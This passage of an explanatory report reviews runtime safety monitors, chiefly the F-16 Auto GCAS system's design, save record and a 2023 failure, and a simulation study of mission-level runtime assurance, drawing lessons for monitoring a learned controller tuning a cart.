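The most extensive operational evidence comes from a system whose unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began recovering immediately. If that path plus a safety buffer touches the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground, so Hobbs and colleagues class it as a temporarily latched design.

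In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical for acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late a recovery could start, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they concluded that a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

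Before the system entered service, testers flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could be nearly 0.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. Edwards Air Force Base reported that more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

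These figures come from the developers, and counting a save depends partly on judging what would have happened without the system. But that judgment is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The record is strong evidence that a simple monitor and a fixed maneuver can work for years outside the laboratory.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that its system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground, which would be a great success for pilots. The approach transfers only partly to learned tuning, because pilots rarely need the system, while a tuner that looks for the fastest approach may push a machine to its limit on every run. If a cart's monitor worked 98 percent of the time and a tuner relied on it 100 times a day, the cart would hit the wall about twice a day.

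A crash in South Korea in May 2023 shows how one fault can disable both the monitor and the instruments. *New Report* (2024), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how an F-16 partially lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within half a minute, its navigation system, Auto GCAS and some of its displays had failed. The pilot couldn't find the horizon in the clouds and ejected at 710 feet. Investigators blamed the power fault and the weather, and nobody can know whether a working monitor would have saved the aircraft. With wrong attitude data, an automatic recovery could have pulled it towards the ground, which is why the requirements forbid a maneuver when a supporting subsystem has failed. A monitor for a tuned controller needs the same rule, and it needs power and sensors that don't fail when the controller's do.

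### Safe motion, wrong mission

Keeping a vehicle within physical limits doesn't ensure that the commands it follows are sensible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this in a driving simulation by randomly injecting faults into high-level commands, such as target lanes and speeds. Monitoring only the vehicle's motion couldn't keep the mission correct. The cart can have an equivalent fault. If somebody enters a parking spot 5 m from the wall instead of 0.5 m, a distance monitor won't detect the error.

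The study also used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to generate commands, and the network alone didn't solve the problem either. This is weak evidence about learned controllers in general, because the researchers didn't retrain the network for the task and had to translate its five actions into lane and speed targets. The result does support checking the commands separately. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for unmanned aircraft that does this, with separate monitors for stability, guidance commands, waypoints and task assignment.
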